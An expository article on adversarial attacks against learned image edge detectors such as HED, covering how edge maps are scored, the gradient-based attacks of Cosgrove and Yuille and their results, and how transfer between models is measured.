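# Adversarial examples against edge detectors and their transfer between models

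## What does a learned edge detector do, and what would it mean to fool one?

Edge detection marks the pixels of an image where one surface or object ends and another begins. The usual output is an edge map, an array of the same size as the image that gives each pixel a probability of lying on an edge. On a screen it looks like a line drawing, bright where the probability is high. Other programs take edge maps as input. *MatchED* (Çetinkaya, Kalkan and Akbaş, 2026) lists depth estimation, segmentation (dividing an image into regions) and image generation among the tasks that edge detection supports. *EasyControlEdge* (Nakamura, Iino and colleagues, 2026) adds medical imaging, tracing roads in satellite pictures and reading floor plans.

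A line of contrast in a photograph doesn't always mark the boundary of an object, because shadows, reflections and printed patterns produce such lines too. In *RealOOB*, a collection of 520 images with carefully checked boundaries, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) include only lines where one surface hides another, and they note that ordinary edge detectors also respond to texture and illumination. Most edge detection research uses a looser standard, in which an edge is whatever people draw when asked to mark the boundaries in a picture.

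### Fixed rules and learned rules

The best-known fixed-rule method is the Canny detector of 1986. It smooths the image, measures how steeply the brightness changes at each pixel, and keeps thin lines where the change is strong. A person chooses the amount of smoothing and the thresholds, and no part of the method comes from examples.

Rules of this kind respond only to contrast, so if a zebra's stripes are as sharp as its outline, the detector marks both. They also treat a brightness jump of a given size the same wherever it occurs, although a jump of ten grey levels is much more visible on a dark background than on a bright one (Garnung Menéndez, 2026, *From the Superderivative to a Relative-Gradient Edge Operator*).

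A learned edge detector takes the same input and produces the same kind of output, but its rule consists of numerical parameters, typically millions in a neural network. A training procedure adjusts these parameters until the edge maps resemble boundaries people drew on a set of photographs.

### How HED works

The published attacks centre on HED, a detector that Xie and Tu (2015) introduced in *Holistically-Nested Edge Detection*. HED is a convolutional network, a stack of layers in which the first slides small filters over the image and each later layer filters the output of the one before. Xie and Tu built it from VGG16, a network already trained to classify photographs. They removed the final layers, which produce the class label, and kept the five stages of filters underneath. A pretrained network used as the foundation of a detector is called its backbone.

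The resolution halves from each stage to the next, so a value in a later stage depends on a larger piece of the image. At the end of the first stage, each value depends on a patch 5 pixels wide. At the ends of the following stages, the patches are 14, 40, 92 and 196 pixels wide. HED takes a complete edge map from the end of every stage, and these five intermediate maps are its side outputs. The early ones are sharp and full of small detail, while the late ones are blurred and tend to keep only the outlines of large objects.

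A last layer fuses the five side outputs. If A₁ to A₅ are their raw values at a pixel, the fused probability is σ(h₁A₁ + … + h₅A₅), where the weights h come from training and σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Xie and Tu average the fused map with the five side outputs to get the final edge map.

A network is trained to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its edge maps are from the human drawings. HED's loss sums a penalty over every pixel of every side output and of the fused map. If p is the predicted probability of an edge, the penalty is −log p where people drew an edge and −log(1 − p) where they did not. About 90 per cent of the pixels in a typical photograph are not edges, so with equal weights the network could reach a low loss by giving every pixel a low probability. Xie and Tu therefore weight each edge pixel by the share of non-edge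 pixels in the image, and each non-edge pixel by the share of edge pixels. With a 90 to 10 split, each edge pixel gets a weight of 0.9 and each non-edge pixel 0.1, so the two classes have equal total weight.

The drawings come from BSDS500, a Berkeley dataset of 500 natural photographs, with 200 for training, 100 for validation and 200 for testing. Several annotators marked the boundaries in each photograph, and their choices differed. Xie and Tu found that this disagreement interfered with training the deeper side outputs, whose coarse maps could not reproduce the many weak edges in the drawings. They therefore counted a pixel as an edge in training only if at least three annotators had marked it, and treated every other pixel as background.

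### How an edge map gets a score

The standard evaluation first thins the raw edge map, because its lines are thicker than the ones people draw. Non-maximum suppression compares each pixel with its neighbours across the line and keeps only the strongest, and a further thinning step reduces any line that is still too wide to a single pixel. A threshold then converts the probabilities into a yes or no for each pixel. The evaluation matches the marked pixels one to one with human-drawn pixels, allowing a distance of up to 0.75 per cent of the image size, or about four pixels on a 481 by 321 BSDS500 photograph.

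Precision is the share of marked pixels that match a human-drawn pixel, and recall is the share of human-drawn pixels that match a marked one. The F-score is their harmonic mean, F = 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. All three depend on the threshold. The ODS (optimal dataset scale) F-score is the highest F that any single threshold achieves when precision and recall are pooled over the whole test set. *GTPBD-MM* (2026), a dataset of terraced fields that uses this measure, gives the formula.

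Suppose that people drew 1,000 boundary pixels in a small test set, and that a detector gives the following results. The numbers are invented.

| Threshold | Pixels marked | Pixels matched | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,200 | 840 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.764 |
| 0.5 | 900 | 720 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.758 |
| 0.7 | 500 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.600 |

The ODS F-score is 0.764, at a threshold of 0.3. If a disturbance of the images adds 400 false edge pixels, all with probabilities between 0.3 and 0.5, precision at the old threshold drops to 0.525 and F to 0.646. But the ODS F-score falls only to 0.758, because the best threshold is now 0.5 and the false pixels lie below it. Similarly, a disturbance that halved every probability would leave the score practically unchanged, because the best threshold would also halve. The score depends on whether true edges rank above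 false ones, so it can fail to reflect damage that would matter a good deal to a system running at a fixed threshold.

Xie and Tu reported an ODS F-score of 0.782 for HED on the 200 test images, against 0.600 for Canny. The side outputs score lower individually, with 0.595 for the shallowest, 0.740 for the fourth and 0.606 for the deepest. The fourth alone accounts for most of HED's advantage over Canny, and combining the scales adds another 0.042. People score about 0.80, which measures how well human annotators agree with one another. Cosgrove and Yuille, who attacked HED in *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection*, measured 0.775 on unaltered images, which is the baseline for every attack result on HED.

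These figures vary by a few hundredths between papers. A retrained HED reached 0.788 to 0.790. Canny varies more. *Fast Path, Exact Path* (2026), a paper on edge detection in low-cost hardware, gives 0.508 for the implementation in OpenCV, a widely used software library. A gap of 0.01 between two detectors from different papers therefore means little.

### Detectors since HED

The first successors kept HED's overall design and type of backbone. RCF (2017) uses every filter layer in each stage of VGG16, while HED uses only the last one. *A Mathematical Survey of Image Deep Edge Detection Algorithms* (2025) describes how BDCN (2019) passes information between scales in both directions, fine to coarse and coarse to fine. EDTER (2022) brought in the transformer, an architecture in which the computation for one part of the image can draw directly on any other part.

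More recent designs borrow from image generators. A diffusion model produces a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. *DiffusionEdge* (2024) applies this procedure to edge maps and obtains thinner and cleaner lines than earlier detectors. *EasyControlEdge* (Nakamura and colleagues, February 2026) reuses a large existing generator, FLUX.1-dev. It leaves the generator's parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on that feeds in the photograph. The model then turns noise into an edge map step by step. *MEMO* (Cheng, Wu and Zhou, 2026), published a month later, begins with a fully masked edge map and fills it in over about ten rounds, starting with the pixels predicted with the highest confidence.

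The table gives ODS F-scores on BSDS500 with and without the usual thinning. The EasyControlEdge figures come from Nakamura and colleagues, and the rest are from a comparison by Cheng and colleagues.

| Detector | Year | Design | ODS, thinned | ODS, raw output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HED | 2015 | convolutional, VGG16 | 0.788 | 0.588 |
| RCF | 2017 | convolutional, VGG16 | 0.798 | 0.585 |
| BDCN | 2019 | convolutional, VGG16 | 0.806 | 0.636 |
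| EDTER | 2022 | transformer | 0.824 | 0.698 |
| DiffusionEdge | 2024 | diffusion | 0.834 | 0.749 |
| EasyControlEdge | 2026 | adapted image generator | 0.857 | 0.79–0.81 |
| MEMO | 2026 | step-by-step unmasking | 0.854 | 0.836 |

The standard score has risen by only about 0.07 in eleven years, but the raw output has improved far more. Without thinning, HED loses 0.20 because its thick lines surround each correct pixel with false ones, which sharply reduces precision. MEMO loses less than 0.02, though its figures are slightly favourable because Cheng and colleagues report it at the setting that did best in the raw evaluation. Every detector from BDCN onwards also exceeds the human score of 0.80. This probably does not mean that they find boundaries better than people do. A detector trained on many people's drawings can approximate their consensus, and its threshold is chosen to suit the test,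 whereas one annotator's drawing is a single opinion.

HED is now an old detector, and the newest ones use different backbones and produce edge maps differently, so results on HED do not necessarily carry over to them.

### What counts as fooling an edge detector

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, by computation, so that a model's output is wrong but a person still sees the same scene. The alteration is called the perturbation, and the perturbation budget ε is the most it may change any pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255. With ε = 8, every pixel value in the image may change by up to 8, or about 3 per cent of the range.

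In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's parameters, so they can calculate for every pixel at once whether making it slightly brighter or darker would make the output worse. Cosgrove and Yuille attacked HED in this way and found it vulnerable. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and look at the outputs.

A perturbation computed on one model, the source, may also damage the output of another model, the victim, that was not used to compute it. This effect is called transfer. For example, if someone computes a perturbation on HED and then gives the altered photograph to RCF, HED is the source and RCF is the victim. Cosgrove and Yuille use a strict definition, under which an attack transfers only if it works without access to the victim's parameters, its architecture or any pairs of its inputs and outputs. Transfer matters in practice because the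 parameters of a deployed system are often secret, while those of HED are free to download.

Most research on adversarial examples concerns image classifiers, which give one label for the whole image, either right or wrong. An edge detector gives a probability for every pixel, or 154,401 of them for a BSDS500 photograph, so an attack does some degree of damage rather than simply succeeding or failing. Averaging that damage can mislead, because a few hundred missing pixels hardly change an F-score pooled over 200 images but may be the one boundary that a later program needed.

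Each value in HED's side outputs also depends only on a patch of the photograph at most 196 pixels wide. In a large photograph, changing one corner therefore cannot affect the edge map in the opposite corner, and an attacker who wants to erase a boundary has to alter pixels near it. A classifier, by contrast, uses evidence from the whole picture, and a transformer edge detector such as EDTER is not limited to nearby pixels either.

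An edge is a difference between neighbouring pixels, so an attacker with a budget of ε = 8 can create a step of 16 grey levels where there was none by raising one pixel by 8 and lowering the next by 8. A person could well see that step in a smooth, dark region. A detector that marks it has found a real change in brightness and is wrong only by the standard of the human drawings, in which an edge is a boundary in the scene.

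That standard is uncertain. Cheng and colleagues note that annotators working on the same task may produce edge maps of very different density, some with only outlines and some with every fold and crack. If a perturbation removes a line that only one annotator drew, it is hard to say whether the edge map has become worse. Comparing the attacked edge map with the detector's own output on the clean image would avoid this problem, but it would measure stability rather than accuracy. Cosgrove and Yuille compare with the human drawings, so they measure damage as the drop from 0.775, the score on clean images, which already reflects many disagreements with the annotators.

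## How is an edge detector attacked, and how far does its accuracy fall?

An attack on a neural network uses the same calculation as training. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on a fixed set of photographs, while an attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the photograph. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how the loss depends on each parameter, also gives its dependence on each pixel value. A colour BSDS500 photograph has 463,203 of these values, three for each pixel, and anyone who has HED's parameters can find out which way to change each one in a single pass back through the network.

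Cosgrove and Yuille did this for the 200 BSDS500 test photographs, and they describe their attacks as the first on an edge detection model.

### The attack loss

The attack needs a number that measures how closely HED's output agrees with a given edge map. Let X be the image, θ the network's parameters, and y a map that labels each pixel i as an edge (yᵢ = 1) or not (yᵢ = 0). If ŷᵢᵐ is the probability that side output m gives to pixel i, the loss for that side output is

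ℓᵐ(X, y; θ) = −½ Σ log ŷᵢᵐ − ½ Σ log(1 − ŷᵢᵐ),

where the first sum runs over the pixels that y labels as edges and the second over all the others. The full loss L is a weighted sum of the five side-output losses plus the same expression for the fused map. A low L means that HED's output agrees with y.

This is HED's training loss with different weights. Xie and Tu multiply the first sum by β, the share of non-edge pixels in y, and the second by 1 − β. These weights fail if the attacker wants HED to report edges everywhere. The map y then has no non-edge pixels, so β is 0 and the first sum disappears. The second sum has a weight of 1 but is empty, because it runs over non-edge pixels. The loss is zero for every image, so its gradient is zero too, and the attacker gets no indication of how to change the image.

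Cosgrove and Yuille give this as their reason for weighting the two classes equally. The original loss is also useless for a map with no edges, because the first sum is then empty and β is 1, which gives the second sum a weight of zero.

### Computing the perturbation

The simplest attack of this family, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step:

X_adv = X + ε · sign(∇L).

Here ∇L is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each pixel value, and the sign function replaces each slope with +1 or −1. Every pixel value moves by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the slopes stayed the same as the image changed, no other perturbation within the budget could raise the loss more. Each change has a tiny effect on the loss, but the effects of hundreds of thousands of changes add up.

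The slopes do change, however, and a single large step can overshoot. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compared one step with ten or so smaller ones on image classifiers. Against a classifier called Inception v3, the single step succeeded on 72.3 per cent of the images and the repeated steps on all of them. Dong and colleagues then added momentum, a running total of past gradients, which keeps the attack from getting stuck at a poor solution. This is the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), and Cosgrove and Yuille base all their attacks on it. They take their notation from *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018). Starting from the original image X₀ = X and g₀ = 0, each iteration computes

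gₙ₊₁ = μgₙ + ∇L(Xₙ, y; θ) / ‖∇L(Xₙ, y; θ)‖₁

Xₙ₊₁ = Clip[Xₙ + α · sign(gₙ₊₁)].

The first line updates the running total g. Dong and colleagues had noticed that the sizes of the gradients vary a good deal between iterations, so the line divides each gradient by ‖·‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of all its slopes, to put them on the same scale. The momentum μ sets how much of the old total to keep. The second line moves every pixel value by the step size α in the direction of the total, and Clip pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original. Cosgrove and Yuille also keep all values between 0 and 255 so that the result is a valid image.

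To see what momentum does, suppose the scaled slope at one pixel value is +3 in the first iteration and −1 in the second (invented numbers, in arbitrary units). Without momentum, the second step would undo the first. With μ = 0.5, the total after two iterations is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = +0.5, so the value keeps moving up.

The settings on HED were ε = 16, α = 2, μ = 0.5 and 10 iterations. A value that moves in the same direction every time reaches its limit at the eighth step. Dong and colleagues divide ε by the number of iterations, which would give a step of 1.6. The difference hardly matters at ε = 16, but a fixed step of 2 is coarse for small values of ε. At ε = 1, every step moves a value to one end of its allowed range, so the attack can't produce anything in between. A smaller step might do more damage there than the published figures indicate.

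### Four goals

The untargeted attack raises the loss with respect to the human-drawn map to make HED's output as wrong as possible, regardless of the type of error. The other three attacks lower the loss with respect to a target map, so the plus sign in the second line of MI-FGSM becomes a minus. The suppression attack uses a target with no edges, and the activation attack uses one with edges at every pixel. The inverse-target attack uses the human-drawn map with edge and non-edge pixels swapped.

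The attacker can also choose any other map as the target. Cosgrove and Yuille give one example, a photograph of a bighorn sheep for which HED produces an invented pattern of lines after the attack. They do not measure how often such attacks succeed.

The untargeted and inverse-target attacks both lower the probability on true edges and raise it elsewhere, but the untargeted attack concentrates on pixels that are already wrong, and the inverse-target attack on pixels that are still right. For a true edge pixel with probability p, the untargeted attack increases −log p, whose slope with respect to the raw value behind p has size 1 − p. The inverse-target attack decreases −log(1 − p), whose slope has size p. If HED is right about the pixel, with p = 0.95, the slope is 0.05 in the untargeted attack and 0.95 in the inverse-target attack. Once p has dropped to 0.05, the two sizes are swapped.

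Dense adversary generation, an existing attack on segmentation networks, ignores every pixel whose output already matches the target. In their 2019 preprint, Cosgrove and Yuille say they did not try it on HED because simpler methods were enough. A stronger attack on HED may therefore exist.

Equal class weights also let non-edge pixels dominate the loss, because they are far more numerous. Cosgrove and Yuille found that this made it harder for some attacks to remove edges. To compensate, they thickened the human-drawn lines by a radius of 3 pixels, so a one-pixel line became about seven pixels wide. The preprint mentions this step only for the untargeted attack, but the conference paper also mentions it for the inverse-target attack. Both versions report the same scores, so it isn't clear whether the inverse-target results used the thickened labels.

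### How far the score falls

The table gives the ODS F-scores that Cosgrove and Yuille measured on the BSDS500 test set.

| Attack | No attack | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-target | 0.775 | 0.728 | 0.637 | 0.445 | 0.332 | 0.312 |
| Untargeted | 0.775 | 0.720 | 0.680 | 0.636 | 0.588 | 0.545 |
| Suppression | 0.775 | 0.752 | 0.731 | 0.702 | 0.645 | 0.573 |
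| Activation | 0.775 | 0.756 | 0.726 | 0.684 | 0.642 | 0.580 |

The inverse-target attack is by far the most damaging. With ε = 4, which is 1.6 per cent of the brightness range, HED loses more than two fifths of its score and falls well below the 0.600 that Xie and Tu reported for Canny on clean images. The damage then levels off, and doubling ε from 8 to 16 lowers the score by only another 0.020. The other three attacks lower the score by between 0.195 and 0.230 at ε = 16, where it is still falling steadily.

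At ε = 1 the untargeted attack does slightly more damage than the inverse-target one, probably because of the difference in slopes. A very small budget can only flip pixels that were already close to being wrong, and the untargeted attack concentrates on those pixels. With a larger budget, an attack does more damage by flipping pixels that HED had right.

### The effect of refitting the threshold

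The threshold for the ODS F-score is refitted to the attacked maps, which affects some of the four attacks much more than others. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, 100 of them edges, and HED gives one probability to all the edge pixels and another to all the rest. The numbers in the table are invented, and the scoring omits the usual thinning.

| Case | Edge pixels | Other pixels | F at the best threshold | F at a threshold of 0.5 |
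|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Suppression | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Activation | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Inversion | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0 |

In the suppression case, a program that uses a threshold of 0.5 finds no edges. The ODS F-score is still perfect, because a threshold of 0.3 now separates edge pixels from non-edge pixels as well as 0.5 did before. In the activation case, the same program marks every pixel as an edge, with a precision of 0.10, but a threshold of 0.7 would again give a perfect score. Only inversion lowers the ODS F-score, because it ranks the true edges below all other pixels. No threshold can then separate the two groups correctly, and marking the whole image gives the highest F-score still available.

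The published scores follow this pattern, with a large drop for the inverse-target attack and smaller drops for suppression and activation. The smaller drops do not show that suppression and activation are mild attacks, because the scores use the best threshold for the attacked maps. A threshold fixed in advance cannot score higher, so the published scores are upper limits for any system that uses one. Under the suppression attack at ε = 16, such a system would score at most 0.573 on this test and might score far less. Cosgrove and Yuille do not report scores at a fixed threshold.

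They attribute the smaller drops to averaging the side outputs and thinning the edge map, which they say protect HED even though its raw output visibly changes. This explanation is compatible with the effect of the threshold. Thinning keeps the strongest pixel across each line, however weak, so it also cancels out a general rise or fall in the probabilities.

The inverse-target attack reverses the ranking. Precision is normally high at a strict threshold and falls as the threshold becomes more lenient. Cosgrove and Yuille plotted precision-recall curves for inverse-target attacks on single side outputs and found them inverted, with poor precision at strict thresholds because the highest probabilities now lie on non-edges. The best threshold is then presumably very lenient and marks much of the image as edges. The resulting map still matches many true edges, which may be why the score levels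 off near 0.31 instead of approaching zero.

Cosgrove and Yuille do not report how much random noise of the same size would lower HED's score. In their later experiments on classifiers, they used a permutation control, which shuffles a perturbation's pixels to keep its size but remove its structure. Without this control on HED, ordinary noise could account for some of the drop of about 0.2 under suppression and activation. Noise is a poor explanation for the inverse-target result, since it might blur the ranking of edges and non-edges but would not reverse it.

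### Which edges survive

Cosgrove and Yuille illustrate the attacks with a photograph of a buffalo in front of a mountain. The buffalo's dark leg stands out sharply from its surroundings, and HED still detects its edge after the attack. HED loses the less distinct boundary between the mountain and the sky. More generally, they report that the attacks usually fail on unambiguous edges and succeed on those that a detector can recognise only from a wider area of the picture. The budget for the buffalo example is 16 in the preprint and 8 in the conference paper.

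The budget accounts for part of this. With ε = 16, an attacker can reduce the difference between two neighbouring pixels by at most 32 grey levels. A step of 100 levels therefore remains at least 68, but a step of 30 can disappear.

In the suppression example, HED still detects the outline of the buffalo, though with a much lower probability. Cosgrove and Yuille conclude that their attacks are better at creating edges than at removing them, and suggest that edges contribute less to the loss because they are rarer. That reason is doubtful for the suppression attack, because its target has no edges. The slope of the loss at each pixel therefore has size p, the edge probability HED assigns there, so a pixel marked as an edge contributes much more than a background pixel. In an invented example with 10 edge pixels at a probability of 0.8 and 90 background pixels at 0.05, the edge pixels contribute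 8 of the 12.5 units of slope, or nearly two thirds. The limit on how much contrast an attacker can remove seems a better explanation.

Another concern is that the attacks might only move the edges. The lines in the human drawings are only a few pixels wide, so an attack that shifted every line slightly to one side would raise the loss a great deal but leave a perfectly usable edge map. In the supplement to the conference paper, Cosgrove and Yuille tested this by measuring the probability of an edge at each distance from the nearest true edge, averaged over the test set. If the lines had moved, this probability would peak some distance from the true edge, but none of the attacks produced such a peak. An average over all edges could hide shifts of many different lengths, but small shifts would not have lowered the ODS F-score anyway, because the scoring has a tolerance of about four pixels.

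### Attacking a single side output

To find where HED is weakest, Cosgrove and Yuille repeated the inverse-target attack five times, each time using the loss of only one of the network's five side outputs. They write that attacking side outputs 2 to 5 is more effective than attacking side output 1, and conclude that the deeper layers are the most vulnerable.

They offer two possible reasons. An attack on a later side output can exploit more of the network's parameters, and it can draw on more of the photograph. Each value in the first side output depends on a 5-pixel-wide patch containing 75 colour values, while each value in the fifth depends on a 196-pixel-wide patch containing 115,248.

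But the F-scores printed beside their precision-recall curves do not support the claim. The F-score is 0.32 for the attack on side output 1, 0.33 for output 2, 0.34 for output 3, and 0.37 for outputs 4 and 5. A lower score means more damage, so by this measure attacking the shallowest side output does the most damage of the five, nearly as much as attacking the full loss.

The two statements would be easier to reconcile if each score described only the attacked side output, not HED's final edge map. Xie and Tu give clean scores for the separate side outputs, and subtracting the attacked scores from these gives drops of 0.28 for the first, 0.37 for the second, 0.40 for the third, 0.37 for the fourth and 0.24 for the fifth. On this reading, side outputs 2, 3 and 4 lose more than the first, but the fifth loses the least. The reading is also unlikely because the curve for the unattacked detector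 has a score of 0.77, which is the final map's score.

The evidence therefore doesn't show that the deeper layers are more vulnerable. All five scores are also close to the level at which the inverse-target attack stops doing further damage, so real differences between the layers would be hard to detect. A smaller budget, such as ε = 2, would test this better.

### How visible the perturbations are

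Cosgrove and Yuille acknowledge that people can see some of their perturbations, although papers on adversarial examples usually describe perturbations as small or imperceptible. The figures below are their measurements of how much the attacks alter the photographs, averaged over the test set at their default budget of ε = 16.

| Attack | Relative size | SSIM | Edge-SSIM | Laplacian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
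| None | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 37.2 |
| Untargeted | 0.090 | 0.760 | 0.342 | 45.4 |
| Inverse-target | 0.107 | 0.684 | 0.281 | 47.9 |
| Suppression | 0.096 | 0.754 | 0.318 | 50.6 |
| Activation | 0.106 | 0.675 | 0.297 | 48.7 |

The relative size is the length of the perturbation divided by the length of the image, with both treated as vectors. SSIM (structural similarity) compares the brightness, contrast and local pattern of two images, and equals 1 if they are identical. The Laplacian measures how sharply each pixel differs from its neighbours, and Edge-SSIM is the SSIM of the two images' Laplacian maps.

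SSIM values of 0.68 to 0.76 indicate a clear loss of quality, and Edge-SSIM values of around 0.3 show that the photograph's fine structure has changed even more. So at this budget the attacks add considerable real local contrast to the picture, which may account for some of the false edges.

The lower budgets better support the claim that small changes are enough. The inverse-target attack lowers the score to 0.637 at ε = 2 and to 0.445 at ε = 4, where no pixel value changes by more than 1.6 per cent of the range. Cosgrove and Yuille do not give SSIM for these budgets and did not ask people whether they could tell the images apart.

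They suggest that a program might recognise attacked images from such measurements. SSIM would be of little use in practice because it requires the original photograph for comparison. The Laplacian needs only the image, and it rises by 22 to 36 per cent under attack. But photographs of grass or gravel also have high values, so a program that relied on it could confuse an attacked picture with a naturally detailed one.

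### Tests on other learned edge detectors

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, attacked two other networks that predict edges. They used Taskonomy, a collection of indoor photographs labeled for many visual tasks, and trained a separate network with a ResNet-18 backbone for each of eleven tasks. Two of these tasks are predicting edges in the image itself (2D edges) and predicting edges in the three-dimensional scene (3D edges). They attacked the networks with 50 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point and applies FGSM repeatedly, with ε = 4.

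The average error, which is the absolute difference between the predicted and correct values, more than tripled, from 0.034 to 0.107 for 2D edges and from 0.046 to 0.159 for 3D edges. It involves no threshold, so it reflects a general rise or fall in the output that the ODS F-score would not reflect. It can't be converted into an F-score, so these results are not directly comparable with those on HED, but they show that the weakness is not limited to HED or to the VGG16 backbone.

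Mao and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect networks with many outputs to resist attack. The loss averages over M outputs, each with its own gradient. If these gradients are independent and average to zero, they partly cancel, and the length of the combined gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. They cancel less when the outputs are strongly correlated. In an experiment on a segmentation network, accuracy under attack improved as the researchers included more output pixels in the loss.

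An edge detector has an output for every pixel, but the theory predicts that this gives little protection if each output depends only on a limited patch of the photograph. In HED's fifth side output, values more than 196 pixels apart depend on separate sets of pixels, so their gradients cannot cancel, and the combined gradient is shorter only because the loss is an average. The budget ε also applies to each pixel value separately, so using all of it in one corner of the picture leaves just as much for the opposite corner.

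Other experiments attacked systems in which an edge detector was only one part. *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) connected HED to an image classifier and attacked the two together with a budget of 8. The classifier's accuracy on 500 photographs fell from 79.3 per cent to 5.2 per cent with FGSM and to 0.3 per cent with five steps of PGD. *Can Shape Structure Features Improve Model Robustness Under Diverse Adversarial* (2021) reports that classifiers that receive their edges from RCF are also vulnerable to attacks on the whole system. An attacker can therefore compute useful gradients through both detectors. These experiments do not establish how far the edge maps themselves deteriorate, because the attacks targeted the class label, which a small change in the edge map may be enough to alter.

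A limited search found no white-box test from 2025 or 2026 on a learned edge detector. The closest recent work, *Edge-Based Learning for Improved Classification Under Adversarial Noise* (2025), is about classifiers trained on edges from Canny, a fixed-rule method. The search also found no such test for EDTER, DiffusionEdge, or the compact detectors PiDiNet and TEED, all of which Çetinkaya and colleagues cite in their work on newer detectors.

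Attacking some of these detectors would take more computation than attacking HED. With DiffusionEdge, for example, an attacker would have to compute the gradient back through every round of noise removal and find a perturbation that works for many random starting points. Random starting points and long chains of computation can make gradients less reliable, so an attack that doesn't account for them can make a detector seem more robust than it is.

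## How is transfer measured, and does it occur between edge detectors?

The attacks on HED described so far all use HED's own parameters, so they don't show whether a perturbation computed on one edge detector also works on another. Cosgrove and Yuille tried their perturbations on image classifiers and segmentation networks, but not on a second edge detector. The closest thing to a direct test is a small experiment with Canny, and the other evidence comes from related tasks. All of this evidence is easy to misread, because the same result can look like strong or weak transfer depending on the measure.

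### The source-by-victim matrix

Researchers usually present transfer results as a matrix, with a row for each source model and a column for each victim. Each cell gives the victim's score on images perturbed to attack the source. A cell is a white-box result if the source and victim are the same model. The other cells measure transfer. Each pair of models has two transfer cells, because an attack may transfer from A to B but not from B to A.

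*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) includes matrices of this kind. Its first author is Cihang Xie, not the Saining Xie of the HED paper. The paper's attack, dense adversary generation, assigns every pixel a wrong label. In each round, it changes the image to lower the score of the right label and raise the score of the assigned label at the pixels the network still labels correctly. It stops when no such pixels are left, or after 200 rounds. An edge detector has only two labels, so on HED this would be the inverse-target attack restricted to pixels that HED still labels correctly.

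The table shows part of their segmentation matrix. The scores are mean intersection over union, a percentage that measures how well the predicted regions overlap with the correct ones. The first half of each model's name is the segmentation network design, FCN or DeepLab, and the second half is the backbone.

| Source | FCN-AlexNet | FCN-VGG16 | FCN-VGG16, more data | DeepLab-VGG16 | DeepLab-ResNet-101 |
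|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 48.04 | 65.49 | 67.09 | 70.72 | 76.11 |
| FCN-AlexNet | 3.98 | 64.82 | 66.54 | 70.18 | 75.45 |
| FCN-VGG16 | 46.21 | 4.09 | 16.36 | 45.16 | 73.98 |
| FCN-VGG16, more data | 46.10 | 12.72 | 4.18 | 46.33 | 73.76 |

There are three common ways to express the damage in a cell. If cⱼ is victim j's score on clean images and sᵢⱼ is its score on images attacked through source i, they are

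absolute drop = cⱼ − sᵢⱼ

relative drop = (cⱼ − sᵢⱼ) / cⱼ

share of the white-box drop = (cⱼ − sᵢⱼ) / (cⱼ − sⱼⱼ).

When the source is FCN-VGG16 and the victim is the same network trained on more data, the absolute drop is 50.7 points, the relative drop is 76 per cent and the share is 81 per cent. When the victim is DeepLab-VGG16, the absolute drop is 25.6 points and the relative drop is 36 per cent. The share is unknown because Xie and colleagues did not attack the DeepLab networks directly.

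The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. The following ODS F-scores for two edge detectors are invented.

| Victim | Clean | White-box attack | Transferred attack | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Share of white-box drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 12.5% | 20% |
| B | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 9.4% | 80% |

Detector A loses more accuracy, which is what matters to someone choosing between the two. But even a white-box attack does little damage to B, and a perturbation made on another model does four fifths of that damage. This share is the better measure of whether two models have the same weaknesses, but it is only reliable if the white-box attack is strong. With a detector such as DiffusionEdge, whose gradients may be unreliable, a weak white-box attack would make the denominator too small and overstate the transfer.

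Relative drops are also hard to compare between tasks. Attacks can reduce a segmentation score almost to zero, whereas the strongest published attack on HED leaves an ODS F-score of 0.312, a relative drop of 60 per cent. A 30 per cent drop is therefore about half the largest published drop for HED, but less than a third of the drop Xie and colleagues achieved on segmentation networks.

### Equal budgets

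Larger perturbations generally do more damage, so the rows of a transfer matrix are comparable only if every source had the same perturbation budget. Xie and colleagues did not set a fixed budget. Their attack stops as soon as it fools the source, so sources that are easier to fool produce smaller perturbations. In their segmentation attacks, the root-mean-square change in a pixel's colour is about 0.003 of the full range, or less than one grey level, while the attacks on HED use budgets of up to 16 grey levels. Transfer from AlexNet to VGG16 is weak in their matrix, but it may be stronger with perturbations of that size.

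Unequal perturbation size also complicates one of the researchers' more striking results. They added together four perturbations, computed on two detection and two segmentation networks, and tested the sum on an object detector with a ResNet-101 backbone. The detector's score fell from 80.20 to 64.52, while the best single perturbation lowered it only to 73.86. But the sum had a root-mean-square change of 0.0040, compared with 0.0015 to 0.0029 for the single perturbations, and the researchers do not report the effect of a single perturbation at the larger size. The test also used only 110 images.

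Recent work still has these problems. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) reviewed attacks on object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object in a picture. They concluded that a fair comparison of the published results is almost impossible. The symbol ε has several meanings. In the EBAD attack, it limits the total change to any pixel value, while in CAA it limits only the change in each step, so the total can be larger. OSFD produces changes of up to 7 when ε is 5. Definitions of success, datasets and the number of images also vary.

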